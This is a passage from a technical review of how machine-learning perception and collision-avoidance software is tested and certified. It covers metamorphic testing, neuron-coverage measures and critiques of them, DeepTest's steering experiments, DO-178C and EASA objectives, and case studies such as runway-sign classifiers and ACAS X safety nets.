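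Recorded driving has the same weakness. The 36,000 point clouds from an hour of driving come from one route in one kind of weather. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how much confidence a run without failures justifies if the assessor doubts that successive results are independent. They assumed the least favourable starting beliefs that fit the evidence. Confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 rose at first as the run grew longer, then fell towards zero. A very long run without failures can mean that the software is good or that easy conditions have persisted, and the second explanation gains weight as the run grows.

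Unlabelled data can provide independent cases without the work of labelling. The tester could collect 30,000 separate scenes, make one variant of each and check a relation. If no pair violates it, the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. But the failure rate on the original scenes can be as high as the violation rate plus the rate at which both outputs are wrong in the same way. Showing that this second rate is below 1 in 10,000 also takes about 30,000 scenes, and these must be labelled.

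### What labels and relations cost

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) puts the cost of a frame in a perception test at between €0.775 and €22.50. At these prices, 30,000 frames cost between about €23,000 and €675,000, which a car maker can afford, but stricter targets are not feasible. The same paper estimates that human drivers cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million km, so showing with 95% confidence that a system matches them would take about 750 million km of test driving without a fatal accident.

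*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) argues that relations are economical because a relation, once defined, can check millions of test cases without labels. The experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this for conventional programs. On average, one to three students, depending on the program, were enough to reach a score of 0.9. Three students spent a total of 13.5 hours, or 4.5 hours each, including training. A supervisor could usually spot an invalid relation in under a minute by reading it.

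For trained models, most of the work in metamorphic testing comes after the test, when people sort real failures from false alarms. This work grows with the number of violations, whereas labelling grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a detector violates a relation on 10% of 30,000 sweeps and an engineer needs five minutes to check each violation. Checking all 3,000 violations takes 250 hours, or 30 seconds per sweep tested. Metamorphic testing then takes less time than labelling if it takes more than 30 seconds to label a sweep, which is likely for a street full of cars and pedestrians. If about a third of the violations are false alarms, as in the studies of driving and language models, engineers spend more than 80 of the 250 hours on false alarms.

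Duran and colleagues point out that each pose-estimation system defines its own landmarks, so labels made for one system rarely suit another, whereas a relation based on, say, mirroring the image works for all of them. But labels have the advantage when a team retrains one detector every few weeks, because the old labels can check each new version with almost no human effort, while each new version can produce new violations that someone has to inspect.

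## Comparisons with code coverage and neuron coverage

Labels and metamorphic relations help a tester judge outputs, but neither shows which kinds of input remain untested. For conventional code, structural coverage does this by identifying lines that no test has run, so the tester knows to try another input. Researchers have looked for an equivalent for neural networks since 2017, and since 2019 they have disputed whether any of the candidates helps find faults.

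### Three kinds of coverage for a braking rule

Suppose a car's software brakes if the nearest obstacle is in the car's lane (condition A) and less than two seconds away (B), or if the driver presses the pedal (C):

brake = (A and B) or C

The program first sets "brake" to "no". Then it checks the rule, and if the rule holds, one more statement sets "brake" to "yes".

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run. A single test with the pedal pressed runs all of them. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of the program's decisions that the tests produce. To reach 100%, the tester needs a second test in which the rule does not hold, for example with all three conditions false. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", but the car would then brake for any obstacle in its lane, however distant.

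Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation rules demand for the most critical software, is stricter. For each condition, the tests must include a pair in which that condition changes, the others stay the same and the decision changes. Here four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

| Test | A: in lane | B: under two seconds | C: pedal | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
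| 1 | yes | yes | no | brake |
| 2 | no | yes | no | do not brake |
| 3 | yes | no | no | do not brake |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | brake |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate A, tests 1 and 3 isolate B, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C. A rule with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. The program that wrongly uses "or" brakes in tests 2 and 3, so a tester who knows the last column catches the fault.

A tester without the last column can use a metamorphic relation instead. If the nearest obstacle is outside the lane, changing its distance must not change the decision. Starting from test 2, the tester moves the obstacle from one second away to five seconds away. The faulty program brakes in the first run but not in the second, which violates the relation.

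Full MC/DC does not reveal a condition that the programmer forgot. If the car should also brake for a red light but the rule omits this, the same four tests still reach 100% coverage.

### Full code coverage from one image

A program computes the output of a typical neuron by multiplying the inputs by weights, adding the products and replacing a negative sum with zero. The same statements run for every image, so one image gives 100% statement coverage. The programmer may write the last step as a decision ("if the sum is negative, use zero"). One image will almost certainly cover both branches, because it passes through thousands of neurons and some sums will be negative and others positive. The decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires no further tests.

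*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei et al., 2018) explains that code coverage is of little use for neural networks because their logic lies in their weights rather than in their control flow. Code coverage remains useful for the conventional code around a network, such as the steps in Apollo that discard low-scoring cells.

### Neuron coverage and its successors

DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced neuron coverage, which treats neurons as the counterpart of statements. For a set of test inputs T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t,

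neuron coverage = (number of neurons in N whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons in N).

Take an image with only two pixels, whose brightnesses u and v lie between 0 and 1, and a layer of four neurons:

- a = max(0, u − v)
- b = max(0, v − u)
- c = max(0, u + v − 1)
- d = max(0, 1 − u − v)

| Image | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1.0, v = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
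| u = 0.3, v = 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first image activates a and the second activates b, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. With a threshold of 0.1, both images also activate c, and coverage is 75%. Adding an all-black image (d = 1) and an all-white one (c = 1) raises coverage to 100% at either threshold, regardless of the network's answers.

Later measures depend on more than whether each neuron is on or off. Several compare a neuron's output with the range it covered on the training data. The table applies five of them to the same two images, assuming that each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1 in training.

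| Measure | Formula | Value for the two images |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | Sections of the training ranges reached / (k × neurons) | 6/16 = 37.5% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | (Neurons pushed below their range + neurons pushed above it) / (2 × neurons) | 0/8 = 0% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons pushed above their range / neurons | 0/4 = 0% |
| Top-k coverage, k = 1 | Neurons that were ever the most active in their layer / neurons | 2/4 = 50% |
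| NeuraL Coverage (NLC) | Sum of the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons / (neurons)² | 0.49/16 = 0.031 |

NLC measures how much each neuron's output in a layer varies and how much the outputs vary together. Neurons a and b have variances of 0.16 and 0.09. Their covariance is −0.12, and its absolute value counts twice. The outputs of c and d do not vary, so the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.49. For a whole network, NLC adds up the values of all layers.

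Surprise coverage scores each input by how far its pattern of neuron outputs lies from the patterns in the training data. It then divides the range of scores into equal buckets and measures the share that contain at least one test input. Another group of measures adapts MC/DC by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions.

Most of these coverage figures depend heavily on a setting that the tester chooses. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured coverage in ten networks at several settings. For one ResNet and one set of test images, neuron coverage fell from 99.9% at a threshold of 0.3 to 43.1% at 0.9. A target such as "90% neuron coverage" therefore means little unless the threshold is also stated.

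### DeepTest

DeepTest combines neuron coverage with metamorphic testing. It uses coverage to choose changes to road images, and a metamorphic relation on steering angles to check the network's output.

Tian and colleagues tested three models that placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition run by the education company Udacity. All three compute a steering angle from camera images. Rambo merges the outputs of three networks, Chauffeur combines an image network with one that keeps information from earlier frames, and Epoch is a single image network.

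The tool can change an image's brightness or contrast; shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur it; or add fog or rain. The search takes an image, applies two randomly chosen transformations with random settings, and checks whether the result activates any neuron that no earlier image activated. If it does, the search keeps the new image, tries the same transformations again soon, and later uses the new image as a starting point. After a set number of failures, it moves on to another image.

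Before relying on neuron coverage, Tian and colleagues checked whether it changes with the steering angle. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Epoch, −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three correlations were statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with many images, but those for Chauffeur and Rambo were very weak.

The next table shows coverage at a threshold of 0.2 for 100 original images, 7,000 images made from them with one transformation each, and the images the guided search kept.

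| Network | Original images | One transformation each | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, image network | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first network | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, second network | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, third network | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The guided search reached higher coverage with far fewer images (254 for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo). But it could apply several transformations to one image, while each of the 7,000 images had only one. Some of the gain may come from combining transformations, and a random search that also combined them would have shown how much.

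To judge the outputs, Tian and colleagues considered requiring the same steering angle before and after a change. Since a car can safely steer at slightly different angles, they allowed some error:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human-supplied angle for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the changed image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and the multiplier λ sets the tolerance. Rambo's MSE was 0.05, so with λ = 5 the rule allows a squared error of up to 0.25, or an error of up to 0.5. The angles are scaled so that 1 stands for 25°, so if the MSE uses the same scale, the rule allows errors of up to 12.5°.

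The rule compares an output with a label, so it is closer to example-based testing on changed images than to a relation between two outputs. It takes from metamorphic testing the assumption that the change leaves the correct angle nearly the same. A large rotation breaks that assumption, so for simple transformations Tian and colleagues counted violations only at settings where the network's MSE stayed within 0.03 of its original value. This filter removes many invalid tests, but also any realistic change that makes the network much worse on most images. They did not apply it to fog, rain or the guided search.

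With λ = 5, they counted 6,339 erroneous behaviours and then inspected them by hand for false alarms.

| Source of the changed images | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 130 |

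Nearly two thirds of the total comes from one model in fog. The total also depends on the tolerance λ. As λ rises from 1 to 10, the count falls from 9,018 to 2,801 for fog and from 23,391 to 3 for simple transformations.

About a third of the violations were false alarms in the later study in which licensed drivers judged AutoMT's test cases, compared with 2% here. The generous tolerance probably explains part of the difference. Tian and colleagues also did the inspection themselves and call it subjective and approximate.

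Only 820 of the 6,339 errors came from the coverage-guided search. If those 820 came from the 1,339 images that the search kept, 61% of those images broke the rule. This high rate could mean that coverage guides the search well, but heavily distorted images could also produce it.

Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch on two thirds of a set of foggy and rainy images and tested it on the rest. The MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. All the images came from one recording and were split at random, so many test images were probably nearly identical to training images, which would overstate the improvement.

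### Evidence that coverage does not track faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) examined the effects of generating inputs to raise neuron coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, report that the study found the inputs can become less natural, and that higher coverage can even go with fewer detected faults. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, add that the 2020 study also looked at whether the generated inputs led to a balanced mix of predicted classes, and that raising coverage could harm such properties.

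Many test generators looked for adversarial inputs, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a network err. Guo and colleagues describe a 2019 study that attributed most of the errors found by high-coverage tests to this adversarial design rather than to coverage. On natural inputs, the study found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and misclassification.

Higher coverage does not seem to make networks more robust either. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 models on 25 measures and found that improving coverage did not help improve robustness. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended an earlier comparison of coverage-guided input generators with gradient-based ones, which calculate how each pixel affects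 the network's error and change the pixels accordingly. The gradient-based method found more errors than coverage guidance did. Retraining on the inputs from one kind of generator did not fix the errors that the other kind found.

NLC was a response to such criticism. Yuan and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and reported that it outperformed earlier measures, but Kim and colleagues found that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For example, coverage should never fall when a tester adds tests, but NLC relies on variance, which can fall. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 for two inputs, the variance is 100, and adding two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

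Yuan and colleagues avoid the drop by ignoring any input that would lower the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the inputs. If the inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 run before those with 10 and −10, the value is 25 and then rises to 62.5. In the reverse order, it stays at 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the lowest value was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied set, the gap was 7.5% to 10.4%.

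NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so the other layers had little influence on it.

Kim and colleagues also questioned an assumption Yuan and colleagues made when comparing measures, that a good measure must rank the original test images above slightly perturbed images that leave the network's answers unchanged. Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime to make 101 mutants of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The original images detected 44 of the mutants and the perturbed images detected 46. This difference is too small to show that the perturbed images are better, but it doesn't support the assumed ranking.

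Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the dispute to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They tested seven measures on models that include BERT, Llama 2 and T5, all much smaller than today's leading models. From 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, they made two sets with small changes such as misspellings. The model still classified the texts in one set correctly but misclassified those in the other.

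If coverage tracked errors, changes that cause errors should raise it much more than harmless changes. In models of Llama's type, harmless changes raised neuron boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and harmful ones by 22.1. Ren and colleagues found that harmful changes raised coverage by an average of 0.32% more than harmless ones. Coverage rose because the texts were new, whether or not the model answered correctly.

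### The case for neuron coverage

The same experiments support a more modest use of coverage, which is to measure the variety in a test set. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with 5,000 variations on a small part of them, and with a larger set of such variations. A good measure should score the different texts highest, the larger set of variations second, and the smaller set lowest. This held in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for text generation. Coverage also rose as expected in 30 of 33 cases when a test set included a second class instead of more texts from the first. The layer-wise measures were the least reliable.

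Surprise coverage has a better record of tracking errors than neuron coverage. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study that kept all test sets the same size and varied the share of adversarial inputs. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, but neuron coverage did not. Neuron coverage rose with the number of classes in the test set, which had little connection to surprise coverage. A tester who wants to track both errors and class variety would need more than one measure.

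*Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, by Zhou, Poon and colleagues, used metamorphic testing to judge coverage measures. It compared them with the violation rate, which needs no labels, and found that some are useful indicators of how comprehensive a test set is. However, Guo and colleagues reported that the correlations changed with the size of the test set, the metamorphic relation and the data, so a tester could not assume that a correlation found for rotated images also holds for blurred ones.

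Coverage might also help a team decide which inputs to label first, but the evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues report two comparisons in which choosing the inputs the network was least certain about worked better than choosing by coverage. In a third, choosing by a form of surprise coverage worked better.

Guo and colleagues still regard coverage-guided testing as central to quality assurance for deep learning, and they want new measures that relate directly to goals such as robustness and fairness. Of the papers on generating inputs that they tallied, 36 counted the errors found, but only eight examined what the coverage guidance contributed. Kim and colleagues, though critical of the approach, have not dismissed it either. They consider the experiment in which NLC guided a generator to be properly designed, and recommend judging future measures by real or planted faults.

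### Combining coverage with relations

The four braking tests reach 100% MC/DC whatever the program outputs, so without expected outputs or a metamorphic relation they can reveal only crashes. A relation can be used to check each pair of runs, but it provides no criterion for when to stop testing. A tester could apply the off-road relation to a thousand LiDAR sweeps or a million.

For conventional code, coverage sets at least a minimum standard for testing, but full coverage by the source test cases does not make up for a weak metamorphic relation. The brain scans that Jafari and Nadeem used as source test cases covered every statement and branch of their programs, yet each relation still missed many mutants.

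*Metamorphic Coverage* counts the code that only one run of a metamorphic pair executes. In the rule-based obstacle detector, if the source scene has no points off the road and the follow-up has several, the code that discards off-road points runs only in the follow-up and counts as covered. Code that both runs execute in the same way does not count, since it is less likely to make the outputs differ.

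The paper tested this measure with five metamorphic testing methods for databases, compilers and constraint solvers. The code that the measure counted overlapped with the fixes for 50 of 64 bugs found by metamorphic testing. The measure also correlated more strongly with the number of bugs than line coverage did, and was 359 times faster than mutation testing. For conventional code, then, coverage designed for pairs of runs is a better guide than coverage of single runs.

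Coverage is not a reliable guide to when to stop testing a neural network. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the 5,000 original texts brought BERT's neuron coverage to 100% (to three decimal places) at a threshold of 0.25. BERT had classified all of these texts correctly, so a tester who stopped there would have found no errors, although small changes to them produced thousands.

Ren and colleagues also measured how much coverage adds to testing with a metamorphic relation. They generated 10,000 variants of 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. A variant violated the relation, and counted as a failure, if it changed the model's answer but kept the meaning. They compared a random search that ignored coverage with guided searches that reused variants that had increased it.

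| Search | Failures in 10,000 variants |
|---|---|
| Random | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone added 15 failures to those found with the relation alone, which is well within chance. All three measures together added 456, or 29%. The guided search with all three took about 265 seconds, but Ren and colleagues give no time for the random search. The random search found failures in 15.9% of its variants, so it would need about 12,900 variants to find the 2,045 failures that the guided search found. If generating and running the extra 2,900 variants takes less time than calculating coverage for 10,000, a tester would do better to skip coverage and run more variants.

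## Certification rules and assurance case studies

The experiments described so far test for failures, but a regulator approving an aircraft needs reasons to believe that undetected failures are rare or harmless. Aviation has an established way to produce those reasons for conventional code. Its central document is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA.

### Requirements, tests and coverage in DO-178C

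Engineers first work out what could happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The answer determines the software's level, which determines how much evidence they must produce.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision coverage |
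| C | Major | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | None | None |

At levels A and B, someone other than the developer must also carry out many of the checks.

Every requirement needs tests, and engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again. For the rule-based obstacle detector from earlier sections, the five-point minimum is linked to a comparison in the code and to tests with four and five points. The five-point test would fail if a programmer had typed 50 instead of 5.

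Engineers measure structural coverage while these tests run. Suppose a programmer added a line that ignores everything beyond 60 m, to speed up a demonstration, and forgot to delete it. No requirement mentions the line, so the tests may never reach it, and the coverage report then lists it as never run. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that code the tests never run can be a sign of unintended functions or of gaps in the requirements or tests.

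### What changes for a trained model

Requirements tracing and code coverage do not work as checks on a neural network. Engineers cannot trace the weights to requirements, because a training algorithm sets them and nobody can tell which ones implement "detect pedestrians at the kerb". A single image can run all the code, so coverage can reach 100% even if the network fails to detect anyone in a yellow raincoat.

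DO-178C has a category for data that changes a program's behaviour without changing its code, such as configuration tables. A neural network's weights seem to fit this category, but engineers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from them, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

One proposed workaround for level D is to train the network before the software process begins and give the finished network to the software team as low-level requirements, DO-178C's term for the detailed design from which programmers write code. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so the missing links do not matter. Engineers still write ordinary requirements for what the network has to do and test it against them.

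This shows that the existing rules can allow a network whose failure would have only minor effects. It provides no evidence that the network works, and it fails at level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements apply.

### EASA's objectives for trained models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written guidance to fill this gap. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning dates from March 2024. For the verification of a trained model, EASA lists these objectives among others:

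- **LM-10:** test the model against its requirements.
- **LM-12:** verify that the model is stable under small fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise, throughout its intended operating conditions.
- **LM-13:** verify that the model is robust in adverse conditions such as snow or fog, and also try inputs from outside the intended conditions and adversarial inputs.
- **LM-16:** confirm that the verification is complete, including tests for every pair of operating parameters.

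LM-12 describes what many metamorphic relations check, although none of these objectives mentions metamorphic testing. The experiment in which Pham and colleagues moved LiDAR points by up to 2 cm is close to a test for LM-12. The applicant chooses and must document how much the output may change. The size of the disturbance must be representative of real operation.

Objective LM-04 requires a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. One classical limit from statistical learning theory is

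gap < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the limit does not hold, and d measures how varied the patterns are that this type of network can fit. With d = 100,000, N = 1 million and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.55. A network with 1% errors in training could then have up to 56% errors in use, so the guarantee is worthless. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks, and points to limits that applicants can derive from a large separate test set instead.

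The concept paper is guidance and not yet law. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human supervision. It keeps the stability and robustness objectives but renumbers them.

The binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA listed robustness testing among the evidence it expects but did not name a method for it.

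### The joint aviation standard and the standards for road vehicles

Industry is writing its own standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation electronics, and the engineering society SAE International is drafting it. The committee, formed in 2019, opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and its committee page gives a target of 31 December 2026. Until it is published, applicants have no finished aviation standard for machine learning to follow.

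Road vehicles have separate standards. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, for example when a camera system works as designed but fails to recognise an overturned lorry. A detector that loses a pedestrian after a 10 cm shift has this kind of weakness, so a violated metamorphic relation can be used directly in the analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles more broadly.

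ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), a guide to testing AI-based systems, treats the oracle problem as the main difficulty and presents metamorphic testing as one technique for dealing with it. As a technical report, it sets no requirements.

### Two networks for runway signs

Certification research has moved ahead of the standards. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, worked through the level C objectives for a system that recognises airport signs from a camera on the aircraft. An earlier level D version only showed the signs to the pilots. The level C version could trigger a warning or automatic braking when the aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission. A version for fully autonomous taxiing would need level B or A.

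The workaround for level D was no longer available, so the researchers changed the architecture. Two different networks process the same image, and a conventional program called the safety monitor compares their outputs. One network is a YOLOv2 detector that runs in MATLAB and was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear. The other is a Faster R-CNN detector, written in Python by a different person and trained on images from the simulator X-Plane. If both networks detect the same sign and their boxes overlap enough, the monitor passes on YOLOv2's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. Under aviation practice, each network then needs to meet only level D, although the whole system meets level C.

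The study covered 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. The researchers met 14 directly and four by testing the network model instead of the finished code on aircraft hardware. They used the architecture to justify the other five, although their own table suggests conventional analysis can meet one of these. The next table shows what replaced the usual evidence.

| What DO-178C requires | What the researchers offered |
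|---|---|
| The detailed design meets the requirements | Tests of both networks on labelled images |
| The test cases are correct | Links from each image to the data requirements it meets |
| Each part of the design traces to a requirement | Two different networks and the monitor |
| Tests cover the detailed design | Two different networks and the monitor |
| Tests run every statement | Two different networks and the monitor |

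The links between images and requirements are the closest substitute for coverage. The requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. Each image is tagged with these values, so a tool can count the images that meet each requirement. Of the 552 images in the published matrix, 48 show snow and 96 show fog. The parameters have 1,296 combinations, but only 166 pairs of values, such as snow at dusk. Covering all the pairs, as EASA's LM-16 calls for, takes at least 16 images. The tags can show that nobody collected images of snow at dusk, but not whether the network handles such images.

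The argument from architecture depends on the networks failing on different signs. If each misreads 1% of signs independently, both misread the same sign in 1 of 10,000 cases. If one network also misreads a tenth of the signs that the other misreads, both fail in 1 of 1,000 cases. The monitor cannot detect an error that both networks make. Separate simulators, developers and network designs make shared errors less likely, but the researchers did not measure how often they occur.

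The monitor is also lenient about position. The researchers set the lowest acceptable overlap (IoU) to 0.32 so that the system would give a valid output more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size reach 0.32 when they share a little less than half their area. According to the curve that the researchers fitted to their measurements, about 2% of pairs fall below that limit. (They report a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. The curve implies about 0.15.)

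The data also limits the conclusion. All the images come from simulators, while EASA prefers test data from real operation, supplemented by synthetic images. Even if the system had made no errors on 552 independent images, the 3/n rule would only support a failure rate below 1 in 184. This is far from the target mentioned earlier for runway signs of fewer than 2 misses in 10,000 taxi operations.

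The researchers left stability and robustness analysis to future work, and metamorphic relations could provide part of that analysis. For example, slightly darkening an image should not change the sign's class, and the tester could check this for each network separately.

### A score for a vehicle detector

The certification process in *Runway Sign Classifier* took a lot of manual work. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) automates part of the process for level D. Its example, Air Sight, uses a YOLOv8 network to recognise military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. Automated checks and human reviewers score each activity out of 100, and the scores are combined using weighted averages.

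| Process | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 |
| Total | 74.7 | |

A total between 70 and 80 counts as "moderate assurance". To check the result, the researchers added random noise to the validation images. On the noisy images, the network reached 79% precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and 75% recall (the share of vehicles it found). The researchers call the loss minimal but do not report precision and recall without noise, so readers cannot judge its size.

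The averages are a bigger problem, because a high score in one area can make up for a failure in another. Robustness testing scored 92 and carries a quarter of the weight within verification. If that score fell to zero, the total would drop by only 8 points, to about 66.7, which still counts as "limited assurance". A safety argument should treat a failed robustness requirement as an open problem, whatever the other scores. The automation is useful because the same tools can run again after every change to the network.

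### A lookup table for a network's mistakes

For some tasks, engineers can check a network on every input it will ever receive. ACAS X, a new family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, advises pilots to climb, descend or turn when another aircraft comes too close. It looks up the best advice in precomputed tables, which need at least 4 GiB of memory. Current flight computers have about 512 MB, so researchers have trained networks to imitate the tables.

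A safety net corrects the errors of such a network. Engineers run the network on every entry of the table and store the correct advice for each input it gets wrong. In flight, the program first searches this list of exceptions and uses the network only if the input is not on it. The combination matches the original table on every entry, and a less accurate network only makes the list longer.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified systems and released the code.

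| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Inputs the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The lists hold about 7,500 exceptions for the horizontal system and 814,000 for the vertical one. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is normally a serious mistake, but here the data contains every input for which the guarantee holds. They argue that the exhaustive check meets several EASA objectives. Under LM-04, for example, the gap between training data and new data is zero because there are no new inputs.

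Christensen and colleagues' size comparison with the 4 GiB for ACAS X is less convincing, because their two systems cover a much smaller range of situations. The horizontal system, for instance, assumes one fixed speed for both aircraft. A plain array with one byte of advice per input would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, which is less than either safety net. Their proposal for a more compact exception list would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. It is still unknown whether safety nets save memory for the full ACAS X, but the argument for correctness does not depend on this.

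The guarantee covers only the points in the table. A real encounter nearly always falls between them. If the 41 bearings in the horizontal table are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart. The program rounds to the nearest point, while the original systems interpolate between neighbouring points, so the program's advice can differ from theirs even though every table entry matches.

A safety net also reproduces any error in the table, but a metamorphic relation could help find such errors. If a tester mirrors an encounter left to right, the advice should change from "turn left" to "turn right", except in ties. The tester can check this on the table without a list of correct advice.

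The method does not carry over to perception. It avoids the oracle problem because a table supplies the correct output for every input. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible values, and no such table exists for them.

### A conventional detector with a proven range

Part of a perception system can still be provable if it uses a conventional algorithm. Bansal and colleagues proved that a classical LiDAR algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x when y ≥ ax + b, the condition given in the first section. A simplified example with invented numbers shows where such a condition comes from.

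Suppose a sensor's laser beams are 0.4° apart vertically. On an upright surface x metres away, neighbouring beams land about x · tan(0.4°) = 0.007x metres apart, or 14 cm at 20 m and 35 cm at 50 m. If the algorithm needs two hits, one above the other, the surface must be at least 0.014x high to be certain of receiving them. If the ground filter also removes everything in the lowest 5 cm, detection is certain when

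y ≥ 0.014x + 0.05.

An obstacle 50 cm high is then certain to be detected up to about 32 m away. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 32 m from about 60 km/h. Engineers can also calculate the beam spacing the sensor needs for a required speed. Testing alone cannot provide this kind of guarantee for a neural detector.

The proof holds only if its assumptions hold. A very dark surface may return too few reflections, and a steep road may cause errors in the ground filter. The condition rules out missed obstacles, but the algorithm may still report obstacles that do not exist.

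In Perception Simplex, described earlier, such a detector checks a neural detector. For the obstacles that the condition covers, the safety argument therefore depends on the proof and not on the network. The two runway-sign networks have no comparable guarantee because neither has a proven range.

A proof about an algorithm does not cover mistakes in the code that implements it. For example, the program that counted points in squares instead of measuring distances departed from a correct specification. Metamorphic relations are most useful for catching such mistakes. If the shift relation follows from the verified algorithm, any violation beyond rounding error shows that the code differs from that algorithm.

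### Relations in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Passed relations can support a narrow claim within it. An applicant might claim that errors of up to 2 cm in the LiDAR points do not make a detector lose an obstacle in the vehicle's lane within 50 m. The evidence would include:

- the source sweeps, with reasons why they represent the intended operating conditions
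- the origin of the 2 cm, such as the sensor's manual
- the rule for deciding that an obstacle is lost, with its tolerance
- every violation, including those that engineers dismissed as false alarms, and the reason for each dismissal.

The last item matters because a team under pressure can make a relation pass by widening the tolerance, as in the drone study, which widened it from 3 s to 10 s. A reviewer needs to see any such change and the reason for it.

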